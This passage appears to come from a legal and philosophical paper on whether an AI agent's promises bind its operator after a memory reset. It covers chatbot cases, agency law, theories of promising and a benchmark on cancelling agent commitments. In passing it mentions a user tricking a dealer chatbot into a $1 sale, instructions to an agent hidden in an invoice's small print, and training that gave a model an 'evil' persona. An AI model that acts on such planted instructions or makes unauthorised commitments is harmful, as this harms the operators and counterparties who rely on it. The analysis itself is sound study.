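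The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages. It based the award on negligent misrepresentation rather than enforcing a promise. Negligent misrepresentation is a civil wrong, separate from contract, in which a business carelessly gives misleading information to a customer it owes a duty of care, and the customer reasonably relies on it and loses money. The claim doesn't require consideration, so it can help someone whose only other claim is a gratuitous promise. It does require a misleading statement, such as "Our policy allows refunds for late parcels" when the policy doesn't. "You'll have your refund by Friday" fits less well because it is a promise about the future.

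The *Moffatt* decision has modest authority. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), a message to a mailing list of contract and tort specialists, the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it a low-level ruling with rather superficial analysis, though the first of many to come. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as a small step from older law on pre-programmed tools. These assessments seem right. Moffatt represented himself, an employee represented the airline, and the airline submitted little evidence. An operator with a better-prepared case could reopen several of the points, though probably not the finding on who is responsible for the chatbot.

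The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) has much more authority and concerns concluded contracts. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main trader. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched outside prices, so its own orders stopped. The exchange's software then wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed the currency ether as being in financial trouble, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. Almost the only seller left was the trading firm B2C2. Its software had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for an empty market, though the going rate was about 0.04. Thirteen trades went through at roughly 250 times the market price, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

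Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. The court held that the cancellation breached Quoine's contract with B2C2. The trades were valid even though no human on either side knew they would happen or on what terms. Both sides had chosen to deal through algorithms and had not kept a right to review the results.

Quoine's main argument was mistake. In Singapore, as in England, a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it. Software doesn't know things in the legal sense, so the majority looked to B2C2's programmer. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept 10 bitcoin, and whether he had set the price to exploit that. They considered his knowledge from the time of programming up to the moment of the trades. The defence failed because he had included the price mainly to keep the software running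 and protect the firm if something unexpected happened. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have undone the trades because any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have realised something had gone badly wrong.

The majority limited this reasoning to deterministic programs, which do only what their programmer set them to do. But nobody at the purchasing firm typed "12%" into the agent. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore law, notes that when a non-deterministic system makes a contract with no human involved at the time, it is unclear whose state of mind counts. Mance's approach would at least avoid this problem, since it depends on what a reasonable person would have thought rather than what a real programmer thought.

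### Two disputes without a ruling

News reports supply closer parallels to an AI agent's promises, but they do not settle what the law is.

Laura Mack, a tenant in Raleigh, North Carolina, owed $3,934.17 in rent. On 8 November 2026, her apartment complex emailed her to ask when she would pay. She answered that she would pay at the end of the month, and the reply was "Paying on November 30, the last day of the month, works". She got an eviction notice on 16 November and lost her home three days later, according to *Woman Evicted After Landlord’s AI Assistant Allegedly Said She Could Delay $3,934* (DRMahfouz, 2026), a personal newsletter that follows reports by the local broadcaster WRAL.

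The leasing office told Mack that the emails came from its AI agent, Olivia, and that the extension was an error. Landymore (2026), in *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal*, reports two details from WRAL's coverage that matter legally. The complex had told residents in December 2025 that the AI could handle their rent and maintenance questions. Olivia's messages were also supposed to be labeled as AI-written, but these carried only the name of the complex and even mentioned a hole in Mack's bathroom ceiling.

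The first detail supports apparent authority because it came from the landlord. A tenant told that Olivia handles rent questions can reasonably think Olivia is allowed to agree a payment date. Consideration is a bigger obstacle, because Mack already owed the money and the landlord got nothing new in return for promising to wait. Her better argument is estoppel, since the email may have led her to put off finding the money. North Carolina's courts have generally allowed promissory estoppel only as a defence, which is how she would be using it to resist an eviction.

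The landlord's answer doesn't address these questions. *How did a North Carolina tenant get evicted because of AI?* (Miraflor, 2026) quotes the landlord's spokesman as telling WRAL on 24 November that Mack already had notice of the eviction and that "a payment arrangement would not change the court-ordered lockout". If a court had ordered the eviction before 8 November, Mack's case is much weaker, because she needs the email to do more than move a due date. The order of events is unclear from the reports. Mack went to the county courthouse on the day of the eviction but failed to stop it. *Woman Evicted Due To Rent Agreement Made By AI Chatbot* (Hill, 2026) described her on 2 December as still fighting, and none of the coverage mentions a ruling on whether Olivia's email bound the landlord.

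The other dispute, from June 2026, was settled in the customer's favour without going to court. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* reports that Zack Giacomelli asked BMW Toronto whether it would buy back his car. "Quinn from BMW Toronto" texted an offer of $27,162.79, exactly what he owed on his loan. He asked for $28,500. Quinn replied that this seemed reasonable, that the team would consider it, and "Let's lock in today at 3:30". A salesperson then phoned to say that Quinn was an AI that had made a mistake, and that the real offer was $20,000. After the Canadian broadcaster CBC got in touch, the dealer agreed to pay $27,162.79.

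Jalopnik's comment that "Canadian law agrees" with the customer goes too far. *Moffatt* was about misleading information and a customer who had already spent money. Under ordinary common-law rules, a counter-offer rejects the offer it answers, though Giacomelli thought he could still fall back on the first offer. Unless Quinn's reply revived the first figure or accepted the second, there was no contract when the salesperson called, and the dealer was free to withdraw. The dealer paid because of the publicity or from a sense of fairness, so its payment set no legal precedent.

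The dealer's sales manager said that Quinn was only supposed to relay offers from human staff, and that an employee's miscommunication had led it to treat the loan balance as the offer. Giacomelli could not have known either of those things, so the explanation would have been a weak defence if there had been a contract. The same article quotes a litigation lawyer, Tanya Walker, as saying of the Air Canada case that "a bot is just like an employee", though the tribunal compared the chatbot to a web page. Both comparisons lead to the same result, which is some evidence that whether a bot counts as a tool or an employee matters less than it seems.

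### What the reset changes

The firm might argue that the agent that made the promises is gone, and the promises with it. But the agent was never a party to anything. The firm was, and people who forget that they signed a lease still owe the rent. (Whether they are also morally bound is a separate question.)

*Quoine* gives this point especially strong support, because the trades bound companies whose staff had not known of them. If nobody needs to know the terms for a contract to form, it's difficult to see why losing that knowledge later should end it. *Moffatt* is a smaller example. A year before the decision, the airline had told Moffatt that it had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The tribunal worked from a screenshot of the old answer and didn't ask what the chatbot would say by then.

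A memory reset may end an agent's authority, but only for future agreements. The operator is still bound by what the agent agreed to before the reset, just as an employer that fires its buyer on Thursday still has to pay for what the buyer ordered on Wednesday.

Under section 3.11 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts until the other side can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has its old powers. If a firm decides, along with the reset, that its agent may no longer buy anything, the new instance may still write to a supplier from the same address with the same signature. Suppose the supplier asks whether to start on a second batch, and the agent says yes. The supplier has no reason to know of the change, so the firm has probably bought another 400 units. A court would have to apply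 the section by analogy, because the Restatement treats software as a tool. But the firm does no better if the agent is a tool, since the "yes" is then the firm's own message. Either way, the firm can protect itself in practice by telling its counterparties about the change.

Section 3.11 lets new commitments arise after the operator thinks it has stopped them. The old commitments don't depend on that section to remain in force.

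A fresh instance can also weaken the firm's position by denying that the order exists. If the supplier asks about delivery and the agent replies that there is no order and the firm will not accept one, the supplier may be able to treat this as a refusal to perform and sue before payment is due. Ignoring the supplier can also hurt the firm. Between American merchants, a business that receives written confirmation of a sale has ten days to object in writing, or it loses the defence that it never signed anything. If the agent ignores the confirmation because it doesn't recognise the order, the firm could lose that defence, though the supplier would still have to prove the agreement.

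The reset affects evidence most. A claimant normally has to prove the claim, and our four counterparties have emails. The firm has lost whatever might have put those emails in context, such as the agent's notes on why it agreed, an earlier message setting a condition, or signs that the buyer had tricked the agent. In *Moffatt* the tribunal drew an adverse inference, meaning it assumed the missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. Moffatt said the bereavement fare would have been about $380, the airline had the real figure but didn't provide it, and the tribunal accepted $380. An operator that answers every claim with "we no longer have those records" risks the same inference.

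Destroying evidence is more serious than failing to produce it, but US federal courts penalise a party for losing electronic records only if it should have been keeping them because it was in a lawsuit or could expect one, it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and nothing can replace them. The court can then do what is needed to cure the harm to the other side. It can also tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable, but only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. A routine monthly reset should therefore be safe if nobody has complained yet, but a reset the day after the supplier's lawyer writes would look very bad.

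Losing records can also favour the operator. If the agent made its promise in a chat window on the firm's own site and the customer took no screenshot, a reset that also deletes the chat log may leave no proof of the promise, even though the firm is still bound by it. Singh's professor escaped a commitment in the same way when the letter went astray. The customer would need the court to draw an inference from the deletion, which is hard if the deletion was routine.

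A reset could erase evidence that the agent's side "knew" of a counterparty's error. If courts extend *Quoine* to language models, they could look for that evidence in the agent's stored reasoning. Suppose the supplier had quoted $8,000 when it meant $80,000, and the agent had recorded the mistake in its notes before accepting. Those notes would help the supplier get out of the contract. If the firm had wiped them, the supplier could argue only from the price itself.

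### Defences that do not depend on memory

Operators do have defences, and they are the ones they would have had without a reset.

The operator may not be bound if the other side had no reasonable basis for believing the agent had authority. If an agent that handles returns agrees to sell the firm's warehouse, the buyer can't point to anything the firm did to suggest that the agent had that power. Limits on an agent's authority help the operator only if the counterparty could have known about them. BMW Toronto's internal rule that Quinn should only relay offers would have helped the dealership considerably if the first text message had mentioned it.

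Operators will probably use the defence of obvious mistake most, and jurisdictions differ on what it requires. Under Singapore's common law, the other side must actually have known of a mistake about a term, though a court can find that someone who ignored the obvious did know. Under a separate, more flexible rule, it is enough that the other side acted unconscionably and should have known of the mistake. American courts can generally release a mistaken party from a contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, unless the mistaken party took on the risk. Under UNCITRAL's article 8, unless the parties agreed otherwise, the other side can't rely on a system's action if the operator could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that the operator didn't expect it.

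These tests help the operator more when a price is absurd than when it is merely generous. Quinn's figure was about 36% above what the dealer wanted to pay, which a hopeful seller could take for a good offer. A 12% discount is similarly believable. The operator would have a much better case if its agent had sold a $20,000 machine for $20.

A counterparty that acts in bad faith often also knows that the operator does not expect to make such a deal. Jalopnik contrasts Giacomelli, who used no tricks, with a user who tricked a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a Tahoe for $1. That user plainly knew that the dealer did not expect to sell at that price. A supplier that hid instructions to an agent in the small print of an invoice would likewise know that the operator did not expect the resulting deal. A reset may delete the best evidence of manipulation, so an operator that suspects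 it should copy the logs first.

A court won't enforce a deal to buy goods under sanctions or to fix prices with a competitor, whether a person or an AI agent agreed to it. The deal's illegality doesn't depend on the agent's records.

Finally, the operator may have set protective terms in advance, such as that only a signed purchase order binds the company or that it may cancel orders placed at an erroneous price. The rulings show how such terms fail. Quoine had posted a risk statement on its website reserving a right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but its main agreement described filled orders as irreversible, and the court found no term that allowed the cancellation. Air Canada relied on its tariff, which sets out its conditions of carriage, but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. A term is much more likely to work if the counterparty saw it before dealing with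 the agent and it doesn't contradict the rest of the contract. Even that may not be enough against consumers, because courts in the United Kingdom and the European Union can strike out unfair terms, and a clause that lets a business refuse to honour whatever its sales agent agrees would be an obvious candidate.

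## Whether a promise still binds when its maker has lost the memory of it

The law would probably hold the firm to most of what its agent agreed, but that doesn't settle whether the firm ought to keep its agent's word. If the refund was a gesture of goodwill, the customer may have no legal claim at all. Someone at the firm might then argue that nobody owes the refund even morally:

1. A promise binds only the one who made it.
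2. The maker of this promise was one particular instance of the agent, and its memory is what made it that instance.
3. The reset deleted the memory, so that instance no longer exists.
4. Therefore nobody is bound.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject one of them. Each premise has some support. People don't generally owe what strangers have promised. Some philosophers think that a chatbot's user is talking to a single run of the model. The idea that memory makes someone the same person over time goes back to John Locke in the 1690s.

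### Why promises bind

A promise can bind someone other than its maker. A receptionist who tells a patient "the clinic will call you on Monday" commits the clinic, and nobody thinks the promise lapses if the receptionist has Monday off. It is more accurate to say that a promise binds only its maker and anyone the maker was entitled to speak for. Whether it still binds them after the maker forgets it is a separate question, which depends on why promises bind anyone.

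T. M. Scanlon argues that a promise creates an expectation that it would be wrong to disappoint. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, quotes Scanlon's rule, Principle F, in full. It applies when one party deliberately leads another to expect that it will do something, knows that the other wants to be assured of this, intends to give that assurance and has good reason to think it has succeeded, and when all this is common knowledge between them. The first party must then do what it led the other to expect, unless the other agrees otherwise or there is some special justification for not doing it. These conditions concern the time when the promise is made, and none requires the promisor to remember it afterwards. The customer also still has the expectation, since the reset did not affect the customer's memory.

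The promise can bind even if the customer spent no money relying on it. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes, describes Scanlon's example of a man with a guilty secret who asks a friend to promise not to tell it. The man would have acted the same without the promise, but the friend would still wrong him by telling.

David Hume traced the obligation to keep a promise to a social practice. People can't count on strangers to be generous, so they developed a convention under which anyone who says "I promise" and doesn't follow through loses other people's trust. A fresh instance has no stake in the reputation an earlier one earned, but the firm does, which suggests that Hume's convention would give the firm a reason to keep the promise. John Rawls gave the practice view a different basis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008)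 explains. The rule of promising requires people to do what they promised unless excusing conditions hold, and anyone who accepts the benefits of a just practice and then breaks its rules is free-riding on everyone else. By that reasoning, the firm would be free-riding if it broke the promise without an excuse, because it already benefited when the customer stopped complaining.

Rawls said little about what excuses someone from keeping a promise, so forgetting could in principle be an excuse. But a practice that excused promisors who wiped their own records would be nearly useless, because an operator could cancel any promise by erasing the agent's memory. Excusing a human's amnesia does less damage, since hardly anyone would acquire amnesia to escape a promise. The practice view is also the most open to change. If people came to treat an agent's promises as good for one session only, much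 as an airline's quoted fare may be good for a minute, the obligation would end with the session. There is little sign of such a convention so far.

Owens thinks that Hume and Scanlon both mistake what promises are for. In his view, a promise gives the promisee the authority to decide whether the promisor must act, and people often want that authority for its own sake. Someone who only wanted to know what will happen could make do with a prediction, which doesn't oblige anyone to make it come true. Owens imagines a man who predicts, on good evidence, that he will be at a demonstration, and advises the organiser to keep him a seat on the coach. If he changes his mind, he owes the organiser a warning, but he doesn't have to go. Had he promised, he would have to go unless the organiser let him off.

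On this account, forgetting is irrelevant. The promise gave the customer the right to decide about the refund, and the firm doesn't regain that right by deleting its record, just as someone who sells a car doesn't regain ownership by losing the receipt.

So under all three accounts, a customer who relies on the promise has a claim, even if the promisor has forgotten it. The accounts differ on whether promisees who never expected performance also have one, which matters for an agent that everyone knows is forgetful.

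### Who made the promise

If a promise does bind only its maker, though, it matters what the maker was, because a reset affects the candidates very differently.

| Candidate for the maker | Effect of the reset | What follows for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| One instance, meaning the model in a single conversation or task | None, as it had already ended | The promise lapsed before the reset |
| A thread of instances, each taking over the last one's context | Ends it | The promise lapses at the reset |
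| The underlying model | None | Every deployment of the model shares the promise |
| The role or persona | Interrupts it, then a fresh instance takes it up | The promise survives, but the role has no money |
| The operator | None | The firm owes the refund |

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, examine most of these candidates while asking which entity, if any, a language model's mind-like states belong to. They reject the hardware because successive replies in one conversation may come from servers in New York, Texas and California, and one chip may handle many conversations at once. They find a stronger candidate in the "virtual instance", which is the model as it takes part in one conversation, wherever it runs.

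The argument rests on the vectors that a model stores as it processes each token (a word or part of a word), which later steps draw on directly. In Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model, a prediction made with 100 earlier tokens in view has 64,000 such links to earlier steps (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions). This is a good reply to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who had objected that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for anything to persist.

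They give the argument for release much less support, because they connect steps within a conversation, and the software would normally have discarded the agent's working state soon after it finished its email to the customer. If the virtual instance was the promisor, the promise lapsed the day the agent made it. A note reading "refund due Friday" couldn't have preserved it, since a different instance would have read the note. On that view, hardly any agent could promise anything for the next day. Agents also create sub-agents, which *Law at the Speed of AI* describes as often short-lived (2026), so a firm could have a new sub-agent write each promise and delete it after sending. Birch's view is even less useful here. He holds that the only plausible candidates for consciousness are the physical implementation and the single forward pass, and a forward pass produces only one token, which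 is too little to express a promise.

The argument for release works better if the thread is what made the promise. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that users interact with virtual entities tied to a conversation's memory. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* relays his comparison with an online shopping cart, which is real and persists even though no single machine holds it. If the idea extends to handoff files and stored notes, a thread would survive compaction but end at a full memory reset, as the argument requires.

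The entity a customer talks to may not be the one that owes the money. Chalmers draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers undergo a procedure that separates their memories of work and home. A supplier who took an order from one of these workers would still bill the company. Beckmann and Butlin likewise accept that questions about consciousness, welfare and responsibility may have different answers.

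It would be odd to treat the underlying model as the promisor, because a popular model works for thousands of firms and a promise it made for one would burden the rest. A firm could also escape its promises by switching to another company's model.

Beckmann and Butlin discuss experiments in which training a model on insecure code gave it a broadly "evil" character in unrelated contexts, and work that finds directions in a model's internal activity corresponding to such characters. A persona may therefore be stable enough that a fresh instance has the same one as the old instance in a fairly literal sense. But a competitor using the same model might have an agent with that persona as well, so identifying the right promisor also requires specifying the role, such as "purchasing agent for this firm". Because that role is a position in an organisation, the organisation owes whatever was promised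 in it.

That leaves the operator. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish "thin" identification, which ties an AI's action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which separates one AI agent from another. They want both because they think the law will need to deter agents directly. A customer waiting for a refund needs only the thin kind, since it doesn't matter to them whether one agent or seventeen handled the complaint. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) goes further and treats personhood as an addressable bundle of obligations that society puts together to suit the case. If people assign obligations this way, the refund would still be owed whatever we discovered about where one instance ends.

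Owens's view of promising raises a serious objection to treating the operator as the promisor. He holds that nobody can promise by accident, because a promisor must intend to take on the obligation. In an example he borrows from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man goes through a marriage ceremony believing it is a rehearsal with a stand-in. He gives every sign of committing himself, yet he remains free to marry the woman he loves the next day. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah disagreed, and thought it was enough to behave in a way others could reasonably take for a promise. Nobody at the firm intended to promise this customer a refund, so on Owens's view the firm might seem to have promised nothing.

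But the firm did intend the agent to deal with customers on its behalf when it put the agent in charge of customer mail, and Owens allows that people can promise things while ignorant of much that they involve. On Owens's theory, then, the firm has arguably promised a refund that falls within the agent's instructions. It has not promised a 12% discount if it had set a limit of 5%, and here the theory departs from the law of apparent authority. The firm may still owe the buyer a warning, and some compensation if it was careless in letting the agent raise a false hope. Atiyah would hold the firm to the 12%, and the reset makes no difference to either conclusion.

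### Whether the reset ended the maker

Locke held that a person extends back only as far as their consciousness of past actions. He distinguished the person from the man, meaning the living human being. Someone who has permanently lost the memory of part of his life is the same man who lived it but not the same person, and Locke thought reward and blame belonged to the person. By this test, the fresh instance did not promise the refund.

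Courts punish a drunkard for things he can't remember. Locke thought this was justified because the court can prove what the man did, but the man can't prove that he has forgotten it. An AI agent's operator may be able to use a deletion log to prove that the agent's memory is gone. In that case, Locke's practical reason for ignoring amnesia would not count against the operator.

Thomas Reid's 1785 reply to Locke describes a brave officer who was flogged as a boy for robbing an orchard. When he captured an enemy standard as a young officer, he still remembered the flogging. As an old general, he remembered capturing the standard but had forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, so the general must be the same person as the boy. But the general can't remember anything the boy did, so by the same test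 he is not. Reid concluded that memory is evidence that someone did something, but doesn't make them the person who did it.

Later defenders of Locke repaired the theory by requiring only a chain of overlapping memories. The general is the same person as the boy because the general remembers being the officer, and the officer remembered being the boy. The repaired theory handles ordinary forgetting by an agent well. If software compacts a conversation and the summary omits a promised refund, the agent has lost one memory, but the chain is intact, so the same agent still owes the refund.

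A full memory reset leaves no chain of memories, so Reid's story weakens the argument for release less than one might hope. The fresh instance has the same model and instructions as the old one, but this shared character isn't enough to show that the maker survived. A second copy started on the same day with the same instructions would have an equal claim to that character, and it promised nobody anything. It is therefore defensible to say that a full reset ends the maker, at least if the maker was a thread. Whether the promise also ends is a separate question, which cases without AI help to answer.

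A woman borrows $500 from a friend, then loses all memory of that year in a car accident. By either memory test, the person who borrowed the money is gone, but few people would conclude that the friend is no longer owed the $500. Amnesia does affect blame. Bernecker (2018), in *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting*, notes that memory loss through no fault of one's own can mitigate responsibility for a past wrong. The woman is not to blame for missing the repayment date, but once her friend shows her their messages about the loan, she owes the money like anyone else.

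A promise made on behalf of an office can bind a successor who has neither the maker's memory nor the maker's body. This matters for agents because one could say they have nothing comparable to the body that a borrower keeps when she forgets her loan. Suppose a university registrar tells a student in writing that she may hand in her thesis in September, and then retires in July. The new registrar has never heard of her, but the student may still hand it in then because the promise came from the office. The retired registrar remembers the promise but no longer has the power to keep it. If he had also personally promised to come to her graduation party, he would still owe her that in retirement.

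A firm can lose everyone who knew about a promise and still be bound by it. When staff leave a few at a time, each trains the next, which gives the firm something like the general's chain of memories. But if a new owner replaced the entire staff at once, the firm would still owe the bank any money it had borrowed. Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explicitly says that institutions can also bind themselves, though he adds that the reason for giving them this power differs somewhat from the reason people have it.

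The examples of the successor and the firm show that an obligation can outlast the person who took it on, if that person acted for an office or an organisation. The purchasing agent made all four of its commitments for the firm. The argument for release fails because the firm owes those commitments, whether or not the agent remembers making them.

### Personal promises and counterparties who were warned

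A more modest argument covers only promises that nobody but the old instance could keep. Suppose the agent had discussed the freelancer's work with her for months and promised to comment on her next report with those discussions in mind. The fresh instance can comment on the report, but it knows nothing of the discussions. When a portrait painter dies, nobody expects the painter's children to finish the picture, and by the same reasoning the firm can't owe comments that no one can give.

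Yet the painter's estate would return the deposit, and the painter didn't choose to die. Bernecker contrasts the innocent amnesiac with someone who takes a forgetting pill before doing wrong, which doesn't reduce their responsibility. A firm that wipes its agent's memory on Wednesday and breaks the agent's promise on Friday looks more like the second person, particularly if it could have saved the notes. The firm has a better excuse if an attacker had corrupted the memory and it had to act quickly. In any case, few business promises are as personal as the painter's, since anyone with access to the firm's bank account can, for example, pay a refund.

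Release also looks plausible when the counterparty knew the agent would forget. Suppose the firm states on its website that it clears the agent's memory every night, and the agent tells a customer who has read this to expect a refund on Friday. Scanlon's theory seems to release the firm, because a customer who expects the agent to forget has not been assured of anything.

This may be a fault in the theory. Encarnacion (2024) objects in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising* that Scanlon's approach implies that some people can't make binding promises when they clearly can. Scanlon discussed a profligate friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes his latest one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expectation theorists must either say that such a friend has no obligation, which seems very wrong, or find another basis for it. Owens's view avoids this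 problem because the friend hands over authority whether or not anyone thinks he will respect it.

A customer can know that the agent will forget and still reasonably assume that the firm keeps records somewhere else. In the same way, a shopper who knows that the cashier's shift ends at five still expects the shop to take back a faulty kettle the next morning. A firm that doesn't want to be bound has to say so, for example by stating that nothing the agent writes commits the firm after that day.

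A clear notice of this kind is effective under all three theories. It prevents the expectation that matters to Scanlon, it follows the familiar practice of saying "but I'm not promising", and for Owens it shows that the firm did not intend to hand over any authority. The notice must come before the promise, since afterwards only the customer can normally give up the claim. It would also need to be more prominent than the agent's own emails, because a customer who reads "you'll have your money by Friday" can hardly be expected to remember a line at the foot of the website.

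### Duties short of performance

A firm that doesn't have to perform may still have to warn people, explain itself or compensate them for a loss. According to Owens, even the man who merely predicted that he would join the demonstration must be sincere, have reasonable grounds for the prediction, and warn the organiser if it is going to prove false. If he fails, he may owe compensation that puts the organiser where he would have been without the prediction. Saying "I'm not promising" doesn't remove any of these duties. Scanlon draws a similar line. In Pomona College's summary of his four principles about raising expectations, only Principle F requires the act itself, and the others allow a warning or compensation instead.

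A promise can bind the firm to much more than a prediction would. Suppose the buyer with the 12% discount plans to order $50,000 of goods over the year and to spend $900 printing a price list based on the lower price. If the agent only predicted the lower price, the firm could avoid owing anything by warning the buyer before the list was printed, and would owe perhaps $900 if the warning came too late. If the agent promised the discount and had the authority to promise it, the firm owes the buyer the full $6,000 reduction. The firm can't choose to send a warning or $900 instead, because a promisor who kept that choice would not have given the promisee any authority.

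A memory reset interferes with the duty to warn more than with the duty to perform. The firm can owe a refund without knowing it, but it can't warn a buyer about a discount nobody there has heard of, and a warning does little good once the buyer has acted. The firm therefore needs to look for the agent's promises before it wipes the agent's memory.

On the "tracing" account of blame that Bernecker describes, people are to blame for a wrong they did in ignorance if the ignorance resulted from an earlier choice for which they were to blame. Someone who forgets a partner's birthday every year and still sets no reminder is more blameworthy than someone who forgets it once. The fresh instance had no such choice, but an operator that resets its agent every month did. The operator knows what a reset does, so it is at fault for not reading the sent mail before resetting. How carefully it should read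 depends on the stakes. Bernecker expects much more of a parent with a baby in a hot car than of a partner with a birthday to remember, and an operator should check more closely when its agent books medical transport than when it hands out discount codes.

Apology matters too. Some philosophers think forgetting is blameworthy when it reveals how little a person cares about someone else. Bernecker doubts that this explains every case, but accepts that a partner who forgets a birthday and then neither admits it nor apologises shows disregard. A firm behaves in much the same way if it fails to pay a promised refund and says only that its agent has no record of one.

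## Who may release or change an agent's commitment

If a customer tells the firm they no longer want a promised refund, the firm no longer owes it. But the agent also gets similar messages from other sources. A manager writes "don't bother with that refund", a colleague reports that the customer has changed their mind, or a ticketing system sends a notice that the complaint is closed. The agent has to work out which of these messages ends the promise, and a new instance has to do so without remembering the promise.

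### Standing and rank

Wei and colleagues say that someone has "standing" if they are entitled to release a particular commitment. The creditor always has standing. So does anyone the creditor names to decide about that commitment, and anyone the operator's policy authorises to release it.

Whether someone may release or change a commitment depends on both the person and the commitment. If an office assistant has promised Alice to book a room, and Alice names Bob to decide while she is away, Bob can cancel the booking but not the report that the assistant promised to Dana. Alice's manager can cancel the booking only if the policy allows it.

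Some research on agents with several users settles conflicts by rank instead. In the benchmark *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a chief executive's instruction overrides an engineer's when the two conflict. *Harness-MU* (2026), a design for software that runs such agents, gives every user a fixed authority level and always follows the highest. Rank is a sensible way to decide whose sign-off goes at the end of a letter. Applied to a promise, it lets the manager cancel something the assistant owes Alice, and it ignores Bob, whom Alice chose. An even cruder rule, "last speaker wins", lets anybody in the conversation cancel or revive a promise.

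When the creditor is an outsider, the operator's policy can authorise someone to release the debtor only if the creditor has accepted that policy, for example in the terms of sale. In Wei and colleagues' setting, everyone works for one company, and its policy plays the role of the group in Singh's notation. Singh lets the group release a debtor, but his group contains both the debtor and the creditor. The purchasing firm's customer isn't a member of the firm, so if the firm's own policy were enough to let its sales manager release the firm from refunds, the debtor would be releasing itself.

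The sales manager can still order the agent not to pay, and the agent may have to obey because the firm controls it. But not paying would break the promise, since only the supplier can release the firm from paying. Someone with authority at the firm can release the supplier from delivering the 400 custom units, because the supplier owes those to the firm.

### Release, renegotiation, delegation and novation

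A release ends the commitment. UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for commercial contracts, treats a release as an agreement between the two sides. But if the creditor offers to give up a right for nothing, the debtor counts as accepting unless it objects promptly after learning of the offer. A customer's "forget about the refund" can therefore take effect even if the agent never replies.

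Renegotiation keeps the commitment but changes its terms, so both sides have to agree. If a firm has promised a buyer a 12% discount and emails to propose 8%, it still owes 12% until the buyer accepts and so releases it from part of the discount. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* gives each set of terms a version number and marks which version the parties have agreed on. A fresh instance that finds both percentages in the sent mail would need to know which one was agreed.

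A debtor that delegates has someone else do the work but still owes it. Under American sales law, as enacted in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-210*, a party can normally delegate without the other side's consent, unless that side has a substantial interest in having the original party perform. The delegating party remains liable if the work goes wrong.

The California Civil Code's *Novation* (2010) chapter covers replacing a debtor with a new one when the parties intend to release the old one. The creditor has to consent because, as UNIDROIT's *Chapter 9* explains, the new debtor may be less reliable. If the creditor consents in advance, the change takes effect once the creditor receives notice of it or acknowledges it. Even after the change, both debtors are liable unless the creditor chooses otherwise.

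Replacing an agent with a fresh instance is closest to delegation. The firm is still the debtor and only the software doing the work has changed, so the customer doesn't have to consent. The customer would have to consent if the firm outsourced its customer service and told them to claim the refund from the contractor instead. If the agent itself were the debtor, every reset would replace the debtor, and the firm would first need consent from all its counterparties.

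Singh uses "delegate" to mean making another agent the debtor, and lets the new debtor or the group do this without the creditor's consent. A system that copied this operation literally could transfer the firm's commitments to a contractor without the customer's knowledge.

### Fifteen situations in a company chat

To find out whom agents obey, Wei and colleagues scripted 1,440 episodes in a simulated company chat. In each, a team member asks the shared assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as ordering 12 monitor arms once a quote arrives. The script supplies the assistant's promise in the same words in every situation, so every model starts with the same commitment. Someone then tries to cancel it, unrelated chat follows, and an automated message announces that the condition holds. At every step, the model can act, check facts or message people. The creditor truthfully answers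 the first private message about the cancellation.

There are fifteen situations:

- Nobody cancels.
- The creditor, a deputy named by the creditor, the creditor's manager or a colleague cancels, either directly or with a hint such as "looks like we won't need it" (eight situations).
- A bot posts a cancellation notice.
- The manager or a colleague reports that the creditor has cancelled (two situations).
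- The creditor cancels, and a colleague then says to go ahead after all.
- A colleague claims that the action is impossible, and the claim is either true or false (two situations).

The agent should drop the promise when someone with standing cancels it. If the agent hears of a cancellation second-hand, it should ask the creditor, and if it is told that the action is impossible, it should check. Otherwise it should keep the promise, or leave it cancelled if it was already cancelled and the agent is now told to "go ahead after all".

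Wei and colleagues ran each situation with eight tasks, three wordings, and a short and a long delay. In half the episodes, the operator's instructions included a paragraph specifying who may cancel a request. They used two tasks for tuning and report results for the other six, covering 1,080 episodes.

They count unauthorised releases and overrides separately. An unauthorised release is when the agent drops a promise because someone without standing told it to. An override is when the agent carries out a promise that the creditor or deputy has already released. A model that never dropped a promise would make no unauthorised releases but would commit an override whenever a promise was released, and a single score would hide this.

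A model may also drop a promise by forgetting it. Wei and colleagues therefore measured how often each model dropped a promise nobody had cancelled, and subtracted that from the rate of unauthorised release. Each pair of percentages in the table gives this difference without the operator's rule and then with it. A negative number means the model dropped promises less often when someone without authority cancelled them than when nobody did.

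| Model | Dropped, nobody cancelled | Override | Unauthorised release (net) | Obeyed "go ahead after all" | Asked the creditor about a second-hand report |
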